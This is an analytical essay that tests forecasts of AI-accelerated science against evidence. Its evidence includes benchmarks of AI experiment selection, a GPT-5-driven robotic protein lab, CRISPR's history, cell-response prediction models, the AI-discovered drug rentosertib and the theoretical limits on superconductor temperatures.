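About 8% of the human genome remained unread until 2022. Much of that part consists of long repeats, and when a repeat is longer than the pieces a machine can read, many different arrangements fit the data equally well. As with the webcam video of the apple, more thought about the same data could not have shown which arrangement was correct, so biologists needed machines that could read much longer pieces.

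### Choosing better experiments

The 20-round project assumed that an AI could halve the number of rounds. The most direct evidence that AI can do something similar comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently 20 models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, but a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. This stops a model from doing well just because it writes better code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only one experiment runs at a time.

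Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt used 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average efficiency 2.3 times the expert's (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that efficiency, the imaginary project would need about nine rounds instead of 20. If thinking were also instant, the project would take about 17 weeks instead of 80.

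The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final answers, however much of the 40 hours they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. AI has become much quicker at matching the experts, but it has improved more slowly beyond their level.

One way to avoid running an experiment is to predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. Even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the simplest guess, that the next score will be the same as the last, and the best possible forecast.

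These results don't transfer easily to a laboratory. The experiments run on a computer, so nobody has to grow, heat or deliver anything, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Scientists often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, so hiding the scoring method probably brings the test closer to their situation.

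The strongest human experts also began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. This habit would matter more in a laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with published research, and it found none with a truly new component. But it found none among the human experts' solutions either, so the lack of novelty is better explained by the problems, or by 40 hours of computing, than by any special weakness of AI.

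*rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a recent paper, propose five small experiments and predict how each would turn out. A team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model, and the agents were less good at judging their own proposals. The millions of copies in Amodei's country could run far more experiments than a single copy, but they may not be much better at choosing them if they all overlook the same things.

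### Autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry most of it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, a process that mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts and sources of energy.

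GPT-5 chose the ingredients, and the robots tested them in plastic plates with 384 wells. They tried about 29,500 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The study that held the previous record had tried 1,231 (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). The cost of a gram of protein fell from $698 to $422.

The reaction usually took 20 hours. Six rounds add up to five days, or about 3% of the six months, so the project could have finished about 36 times sooner if everything else had been instant. The rest of the time had to cover designing the experiments, passing dozens of plates through shared machines, obtaining new chemicals and making better bacterial extract. Some of this was already getting faster, since the first three rounds took four months and the last three took two. For this kind of biology, the unavoidable waiting is a small part of the total,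 which supports Amodei's argument.

Much of the remaining work was physical, and people did it. Ginkgo's staff prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the instructions for the robots. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that results for identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. The staff tested the solutions by hand, diluted some and replaced others, and reduced the typical variation to 17%. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs had serious mistakes. In one, a unit conversion error left only two kinds of sugar in the wells.

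It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and also switched to better DNA and bacterial extract. Buntz reports that Michael Jewett, who led the earlier study, considered the new recipe broadly similar to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested the cheaper ingredients central to Jewett's result before the team gave it his paper.

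The study also shows that a faster test can be misleading. The plates were a quick substitute for the larger tubes in which Jewett's team had set the record, but the tubes let in more oxygen. Of the six best recipes, the one that made the cheapest protein in tubes made the least protein in the plates. The one that made the most in the plates came fifth in the tubes, although its plate results varied widely. The staff therefore had to repeat the most promising tests in tubes by hand. When they tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard method. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the result may not apply to other proteins, and that people were still needed to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals.

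Berkeley's A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. That could mean that each experiment finishes 100 times sooner, or that the lab processes many samples at once. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) lists eight furnaces and 100 to 200 samples a day, so much of the speed probably comes from working in parallel and through the night. That helps a chemist who has a long list of recipes to try, but does less for one who needs each result before choosing the next recipe. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories report how long each batch takes, how many devices run at once and how many attempts fail. Those figures would show whether a laboratory finishes each experiment sooner or runs more of them at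 once.

Robots also break down. If an experiment takes 100 steps and each step works 99% of the time, only 37% of experiments finish without a fault. At 99.9% per step, 90% do. The robots at A-Lab can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills at night. Sisson describes graduate students getting an alert, checking the cameras from bed and trying to fix the problem remotely.

Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* that current designs often assume nearly perfect automation. Engineers program a robot arm to find each object in an exact place, so a small misalignment can stop the whole process. Wu and colleagues let a person steer the arm remotely with a 3D mouse, and tested this on problems such as a dropped vial and a missing holder. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory where an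 AI agent can handle some faults itself, but a human must step in if the same fault occurs twice in a row.

Some faults set off no alarm. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of an instrument whose calibration slowly drifts, so that this week's measurements no longer match last week's. An AI that trusts these measurements will choose its next experiments badly, and the error can spread through the whole series. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a survey of laboratories that work with soft materials such as gels, finds that physical problems such as clogged dispensers, drifting instruments and ageing chemicals cause more failures than slightly poor choices of experiment.

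More capable AI should help with many of these problems. It could notice a spill on camera, repeat a standard measurement to check whether an instrument has drifted, or design a dispenser that clogs less often. Engineers would still have to build the new equipment and find its faults by using it. Even if the equipment never failed, Ginkgo's reaction would still take 20 hours, and a clinical trial that measures how long patients survive would still take several years.

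## Biology and medicine

Amodei's most definite forecast is about biology. He expects powerful AI to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". Doctors would prevent or cure nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, eliminate most cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. Some of this would continue existing trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and another 75 years at that rate would cut them by 78%.

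### How the forecast works

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or to change them precisely. He thinks these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR gene editing and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take 50 to 100 years.

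Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though both would be speed-ups of a hundredfold or more. The two cases differ because experiments and new equipment impose a fixed delay. If a round of experiments takes two years, nothing that depends on the results can happen within one year, but a great deal of work can be done in parallel over ten.

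The forecast also assumes that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make overall progress only 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years about 27.

Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Successful projects are often small and cheap, and most don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

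The repeated successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 200 equally good laboratories made 50 major discoveries between them at random. There are 1,225 possible pairs of discoveries, and each pair has a 1 in 200 chance of coming from the same laboratory, so about six pairs would come from the same laboratory by luck. Scientists who succeed repeatedly are probably more skilled than most, but they also tend to have more money and better equipment, which an AI would need too. Cheap projects can also rely on expensive ones. AlphaFold, for instance, learned from an archive of protein structures that took decades to fill.

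### CRISPR's 25-year delay

Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If they already had the necessary facts, a cleverer scientist could have saved most of that time.

But the early discoverers of CRISPR had only some unexplained repeats in a bacterium's DNA. In 2005, researchers reported matches with viral DNA that hinted at the repeats' purpose. They could hardly have found these matches much earlier, because the first complete bacterial genome was published in 1995 and databases then held few viral sequences.

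Scientists saw possible uses for CRISPR almost as soon as the yoghurt experiment confirmed in 2007 that it was an immune system. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that a CRISPR system attacks DNA, and pointed out that the ability to destroy any chosen DNA sequence could be useful outside bacteria. Researchers did not yet know all the parts they would need. In 2011, Emmanuelle Charpentier's team discovered a second piece of RNA that the system depends on. Fifteen months later, Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could direct the CRISPR enzyme Cas9 to cut DNA almost wherever they chose.

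For most of the 25 years, then, biologists lacked results more than insight. But the missing results were fairly easy to get, so this weakens Amodei's example less than it might seem. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a virus within days, and the experiments between 2005 and 2012 mostly used ordinary laboratory methods. A large team working on CRISPR in the 1990s could probably have sequenced the viruses itself and reached gene editing years sooner.

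The team would first have needed a reason to study CRISPR, which was then one of many unexplained oddities in bacterial DNA. Millions of AI copies could investigate many such oddities at once, if they had enough laboratories. They might also judge new ideas faster than people do. Francisco Mojica, one of the scientists who proposed that CRISPR was part of an immune system, spent more than a year trying to get a journal to publish the idea.

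### Slow cells and poor data

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the magazine Asimov Press, replied to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress* (November 2024). McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but argues that slow experiments and poor measurements hold biology back more than a lack of computing does.

Biologists often can't predict even simple things about cells, such as whether a gene from a common weed will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* is the most studied of all microbes, but hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have no known function. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. Related proteins sometimes do a missing protein's work, which makes the effect of losing a gene hard to predict. Most instruments also capture a cell at a single moment, so biologists rarely see how it changes.

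McCarty writes that experiments are slow because living things grow slowly. Turning one cell into a million takes 20 doublings, which is nearly seven hours for *E. coli* but about 20 days for human cells. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* would need only about three hours, so biologists could speed up some work by switching species, but not work that requires human cells.

Materials are expensive too. One letter of made-to-order DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2024, but the price stopped falling in about 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, which cost about $300, so the DNA for testing 100,000 designs would cost $30 million, not counting the cost of growing cells. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* partly blames strong patents and suppliers with high profit margins, which prevent the kind of price competition that made electronics cheap.

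Amodei had already answered one version of this objection in his original essay. Many biologists say that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis, whereas powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that does all the work of research. It would design experiments, invent new ways to measure things, and run the experiments by controlling robots or by directing people, as a professor does with graduate students.

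Better instruments are a good answer to the complaint about data quality, because they can make poor data a temporary problem. McCarty gives the example of mapping every connection in a mouse's brain. By one estimate, this would take 17 years and cost $10 billion, but the research group E11 Bio hopes to develop technology that could do it for under $100 million. McCarty thinks people could remove biology's bottlenecks without AI, but would probably do so faster with it.

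It is a weaker answer to the complaint about speed. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why one of its projects kept failing. A chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the dishes and interfering with a reaction. An AI might have solved this sooner, but only if a camera or a person had noticed the oily film on the liquid, or if the AI had tested for contamination.

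Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compare biology with mathematics. In mathematics, a computer can easily check many proposed answers, so an AI can generate huge numbers of them and keep those that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question. An AI biologist could avoid many of these tests if it could predict their results.

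### Predicting how a cell will respond

More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. Existing models still cannot reliably predict what happens when someone raises or lowers a gene's activity.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from data on millions of cells before being adapted to a particular task. The first test used data from human leukaemia cells in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, then measured the activity of 19,264 genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for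 the other pairs.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared the models with a very simple rule. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will multiply it by six. The rule was more accurate than any of the models.

By definition, the rule can't predict when two genes will have a surprising combined effect. About 4% of the effects in the data were surprising in this sense, and these are often the ones a biologist most wants to know about. The models found them no better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

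In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene when their training data contained no experiments on that gene. None consistently did better than simply predicting the average result of the experiments in the training data. The best predictions came from a simple linear model that had learned from experiments altering genes in a different type of cell. Learning from large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly.

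That difference makes sense because more observations of undisturbed cells may never reveal why two genes are always active together. One may control the other, or a third gene may control both, and altering one of the two can show which is true. AlphaFold had a large archive of measured answers to the exact question it had to solve, while these models had data on relatively few altered genes, in a few types of cell. The models' failure is therefore better evidence of a shortage of data than of a limit on intelligence. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, mostly of cancer cells.

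Other studies have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reported that a simple method developed at Pfizer outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues) found that simple averages did about as well as leading methods across ten datasets.

Researchers now disagree about whether such tests are fair. Many alterations may change a cell in similar ways, for example by putting it under stress. A model that always predicts the average altered cell can then score well, even though its prediction is the same whichever gene is altered. Slides from the European laboratory EMBL (2025) describe two proposed solutions. Viñas Torné and colleagues judge each prediction against the other altered cells instead of unaltered ones. Miller and colleagues choose scores that clearly separate informative predictions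 from uninformative ones, and on those scores deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines.

Newer work has not settled the dispute. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open and recommends choosing evaluation scores that suit the intended use. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. It tested a slightly different task, predicting how a new group of cells would respond to a known stimulus.

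A company looking for a drug needs to know which gene has an unusual effect, so predicting the average effect is useless to it even when that prediction scores well. A model with a small advantage on a score that measures how well it finds such genes could still help the company decide which experiments to run first.

### From discovery to drug

Even a perfect model of a cell would not show what a drug does to a whole person. A new tool can also take more than a decade to produce a treatment. Scientists learned to direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Markov Bio argues in an essay on biomedical progress that medicine has not yet sped up as much as basic research has. Although the cost of reading a genome collapsed after 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only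 about twice as many new drugs a year around 2020 as it had in the 2000s.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib shows how much AI has changed this process so far. It is the first drug to reach a late-stage trial after AI both identified its target and designed its molecule, according to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026). The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis.

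*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found it. One program combined data from diseased lungs with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, trials and grant applications. It looked for little-studied enzymes from one family that a small molecule could block, and ranked TNIK first. Biologists had already linked TNIK to scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

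A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape other scientists had already measured. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Some early molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years.

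*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the drug rentosertib, which had already been through safety tests in healthy volunteers. In the trial, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and researchers measured how much air they could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

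The difference, about 119 millilitres, is encouraging but uncertain. Combining the two groups' margins of error gives a rough interval from −10 to 250 millilitres, so the drug may have had no effect on the lungs. The trial mainly tested safety, and about as many patients had side effects on the drug as on the placebo. Some patients stopped the treatment early, most often because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

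A phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval, will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for a year. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in September 2026. Drugs for this disease have often shown promise in early trials and then failed in later ones. When another drug, nerandomilast, succeeded in 2024, its maker said in a press release that no other phase 3 trial in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) had met its main goal for a decade, as Healio (2024) reported. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) reports that, in a trial of 1,177 patients, those on the higher dose lost 68.8 millilitres less lung capacity than those on the placebo.

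So far, rentosertib shows that AI can find a candidate drug faster. The phase 3 trial will test whether the drug works, but one success or failure can't show whether AI picks better drugs in general. AI chose rentosertib's target in 2019, and today's AI might choose a better one.

### Waiting for biology and waiting for people

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, says that AI helps a company reach a candidate quickly, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's planned dates. Counting from the first dose in September 2026, they divide the remaining four years as follows:

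| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting patients, to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patient and collecting results, to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application, to March 2030 | 3 |
| Official review, to September 2030 | 6 |

Only the year of treatment depends on how fast the disease develops. Recruitment takes two years. The trial has 47 centres, so each has to find about one patient every four months. More centres could recruit faster, and the hospitals that tested COVID-19 vaccines enrolled tens of thousands of people within months.

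The whole project, from choosing the target to approval, would take nearly 11 years. Insilico found a candidate in 18 months instead of 2.5 to 4 years, which made the whole project only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy wastes time, but he argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, by the usual standard of proof, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

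n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the drug's average benefit and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. If σ is 300 millilitres and Δ is 69, about the benefit of nerandomilast, each group needs about 300 patients. A drug that worked twice as well would need only 75 per group. If its benefit built up steadily, it would also produce in six months the difference that the weaker drug produced in a year. But a more effective drug would not shorten the wait for a side effect that takes a year to appear.

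Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months and arguably should have taken two. But in Pfizer's trial, volunteers took two doses three weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. To approve the vaccine in two months, regulators would have had to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers, or accept antibody levels as evidence that it worked. That may have been worth doing in a pandemic, but it would have required a decision about acceptable risk as well as better science.

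Running many trials at once creates a different problem, a shortage of patients. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 in every 100,000 Americans develop IPF each year, or about 23,000 people. A hundred trials the size of nerandomilast's would need about 118,000 patients, or about five years of new American cases. More effective drugs would need smaller trials, and trials could recruit in other countries, but a country of geniuses could still invent drugs for a rare disease faster than trials could recruit patients to test them.

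AI could save more time by reducing failures. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to one in two, a company would need two attempts on average instead of ten, even if each trial took as long as before. Amodei hopes better experiments on cells and animals, or simulations, will make this possible. He expects a good drug to take about a year from start to finish, and thinks a few attempts would be enough. For a disease like IPF, in which patients get measurably worse within a year, two or three attempts could fit into his five to ten years if hospitals recruited and regulators acted quickly.

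Ageing is much harder to fit into that schedule. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it. Insilico studies ageing with "clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins. A drug that slowed such a clock could show results within months. But, as with the heated plastic used to simulate 20 years of wear, someone would first have to check that people whose clocks slow down live longer.

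## Room-temperature superconductivity

A new material is much quicker to test than a new drug. A chemist can often make a sample in a few days and find out within hours whether it is a superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance. Hospital MRI scanners already use superconducting magnets, but every known superconductor that works at ordinary pressure must be kept below −120 °C, and most must be far colder. A superconductor that worked at room temperature could carry electricity over long distances with almost no loss.

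The hard part is deciding what to make. About 80 elements have a stable form, and the best superconductor at ordinary pressure contains five of them. There are 24 million possible sets of five. An autonomous laboratory that made 200 samples a day would need about 330 years to try one recipe for each set, and the right set can still fail if the proportions or the furnace temperature are wrong. A thousand such laboratories could try one recipe for each set in four months, but trying a thousand recipes for each would take them about 330 years. Even a country of geniuses would have to rule out most of the possibilities by calculation, and how well that works depends on the kind of superconductor.

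### What makes a superconductor

In an ordinary wire, electrons lose some of their energy as heat when they bump into impurities and vibrating atoms. In 1911 physicists found that the resistance of mercury vanished when they cooled it to 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. The temperature below which a material's resistance vanishes is called its critical temperature. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and a room at 20 °C is at 293 K. A superconductor also pushes magnetic fields out of itself, which is why a magnet can float above one. Physicists usually want to see both zero resistance and this expulsion of magnetic fields before they believe a claim of superconductivity.

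In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductors like mercury work. An electron moving through the metal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly inwards. The atoms are heavy and slow, so they are still close together after the electron has gone, and the extra positive charge there attracts a second electron, binding the two into a pair. All the pairs move together in one quantum state, and a collision can't slow a pair without breaking it apart, which takes a minimum amount of energy. Below the critical temperature, there is too little heat to break the pairs.

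Physicists call materials that work this way conventional. In unconventional superconductors, something other than vibrations seems to pair the electrons, and physicists disagree about what it is. The best known are the cuprates, ceramics containing layers of copper and oxygen. *Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning* (2025) notes that competing theories of these materials don't give a figure for the critical temperature.

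In some cuprates, electrons lose part of their normal range of energies well above the critical temperature, an effect known as the pseudogap. After forty years of measurements, physicists still disagree about whether the pseudogap is an early stage of electron pairing or a rival state that hinders superconductivity. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes new evidence that the pseudogap and superconductivity compete.

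### Estimating a critical temperature

For conventional superconductors, physicists can estimate the critical temperature T_c with the McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula:

T_c = (ω/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ))]

Here exp[x] means e^x, and ω is the average frequency of the atoms' vibrations, converted into kelvin. λ measures how strongly those vibrations bind electrons together, and μ* measures how much the electrons' repulsion works against that binding. For most metals, μ* is about 0.1.

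Take λ = 2 and μ* = 0.1. The top of the fraction is 1.04 × 3, or 3.12, and the bottom is 2 − 0.1 × 2.24, or 1.776. Dividing gives 1.757, and e^−1.757 is about 0.173. After dividing by 1.2, the critical temperature comes to 0.144 times ω. A material with ω of 1,000 K would superconduct up to about 144 K, and one with ω of 2,000 K up to about 288 K, or 15 °C. Weaker binding gives much lower figures:

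| λ | ω = 500 K | ω = 1,000 K | ω = 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 K | 12 K | 24 K |
| 1 | 35 K | 70 K | 139 K |
| 2 | 72 K | 144 K | 288 K |

Light atoms vibrate fastest, so the physicist Neil Ashcroft suggested in 1968 that hydrogen, the lightest element, would superconduct at a high temperature if enough pressure turned it into a metal.

Unfortunately, a high ω tends to go with a low λ. Fast vibrations mean stiff bonds, and atoms held by stiff bonds hardly move when an electron passes. All else equal, λ is inversely proportional to the square of ω. For a material with ω = 1,000 K and λ = 0.5, the formula gives a critical temperature of 12 K. Softer bonds that halved ω to 500 K would raise λ to 2 and the critical temperature to 72 K. Halving ω again would raise λ to 8, but the formula then gives only 59 K.

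That last figure is unreliable, because the formula is only approximate when the binding is strong. *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) says the formula holds only up to a λ of about 1.5. For a hypothetical compound of aluminium, osmium and hydrogen with a λ of about 3.2, it gives 38 K, while a fuller calculation gives 100 K. In the fuller theory, softening the bonds further would make the critical temperature level off instead of falling. The figures for λ = 2 are therefore rough, and probably somewhat low.

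### Discoveries without a theory

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. They had a hunch about how strongly electrons might distort such crystals, but no theory predicted the result, and most similar ceramics don't conduct at all. At the time, physicists thought superconductivity would not occur above 30 or 40 K. Within months, other researchers had replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. By 1993 a copper-oxide ceramic containing mercury had reached 133 K.

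The cuprates are typical in this respect. Of the more than 7,000 known superconductors, only about 20 were found through theory, according to *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. et al., 2025) describes the cuprates, the iron-based superconductors and the recently found nickelates as accidental discoveries. This is not quite fair to the nickelates, which physicists had spent about 20 years trying to make superconduct because they resemble cuprates. But the physicists were relying on that resemblance and had no calculation of what temperature to expect.

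These numbers are good evidence that experiment has led the field, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do, because for most of the century after 1911 nobody could calculate λ for a real material. Physicists missed magnesium diboride, for example. Chemists had known the compound since the 1950s and could buy it from suppliers, but nobody reported cooling it far enough to see it superconduct until 2001. It is a conventional superconductor with a critical temperature of 39 K, still the record for that kind at ordinary pressure. Theorists explained it within weeks, using methods they already had. Gao and colleagues note that a simple version of the calculation gives a result almost a factor of two too low, but even a prediction of 20 K would have made the compound worth testing. An AI that worked through the known compounds in the late 1990s could have found it years early.

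### Hydrides

The best evidence that theory can predict superconductors before experiments find them comes from the hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen. In 2014 one team calculated that hydrogen sulphide would superconduct at about 80 K under high pressure. Another calculated that a compound with more hydrogen, H3S, would superconduct at 191 to 204 K under 200 gigapascals (GPa), about two million times atmospheric pressure. Mikhail Eremets and colleagues in Germany set out to test the 80 K prediction by squeezing hydrogen sulphide between two diamonds. In 2015 they reported superconductivity at 203 K under about 155 GPa. The pressure had broken down the hydrogen sulphide and formed H3S, the compound the second team had studied.

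Lanthanum hydride, LaH10, was a clearer success. In 2017 theorists predicted that it would superconduct at 274 to 286 K under 210 GPa. Two years later, one laboratory measured superconductivity at 250 K under about 170 GPa, and another at about 260 K under 190 GPa. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reports that adding scandium raises the temperature to 298 K, or 25 °C. Theorists had proposed this compound first, too. *Nature* has retracted two earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity in hydrides, so other laboratories will need to reproduce this result.

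| Material | Year | Critical temperature | Pressure | Theory first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1911 | 4.2 K | ordinary | no |
| Yttrium cuprate | 1987 | 93 K | ordinary | no |
| Mercury cuprate | 1993 | 133 K | ordinary | no |
| Magnesium diboride | 2001 | 39 K | ordinary | no |
| H3S | 2015 | 203 K | 155 GPa | yes |
| LaH10 | 2019 | 250–260 K | 170–190 GPa | yes |

The hydrides show that new superconductors are not always found by experiment alone. They are conventional superconductors, so existing theory applies to them, and experimenters used its predictions to choose which elements to compress between diamonds. But the hydrides superconduct only at pressures like those in the Earth's core, so they can't be used in power lines.

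### How high can it go at ordinary pressure?

Some physicists have estimated the highest possible critical temperature from the fundamental constants of nature. Their estimates for conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure run from 300 to 600 K, which would allow superconductivity at room temperature. One estimate assumes that all the vibrations have a frequency of 3,680 K, close to the highest an atom could reach, and that λ is 2. The formula above then gives about 530 K.

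Gao and colleagues checked these assumptions against calculations for more than 20,000 metals, many of them hypothetical. Some hydrides have vibrations as fast as 5,400 K, but the fastest vibrations barely affect the electrons, so the average used in the formula rarely exceeds 1,800 K. With λ = 2, that average would allow superconductivity up to 260 K, or −13 °C, but no material in the collection came close to having both values. Materials with fast vibrations usually had weak binding, and vice versa.

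The best two were compounds of lithium and hydrogen with either silver or gold. Their calculated critical temperatures are 109 and 116 K by one method and 83 and 91 K by another. Gao and colleagues conclude that the practical limit at ordinary pressure is about 100 to 120 K. They stress that no law of physics rules out a higher critical temperature, but consider conventional superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure extremely unlikely.

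Even 100 K may be hard to reach, because the best candidates are less stable than the substances they could break up into. The gold compound could release 0.17 electronvolts (eV) per atom by breaking up, and the silver one 0.32 eV. Diamond, which lasts indefinitely even though graphite is more stable, could release only about 0.03 eV per atom by turning into graphite. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) predicts more than 40 hydrides that would superconduct at ordinary pressure, the best at about 100 K, but nobody has made them yet. When chemists tried to make a promising compound of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen, Mg2IrH6, they got Mg2IrH5, which has one fewer hydrogen atom.

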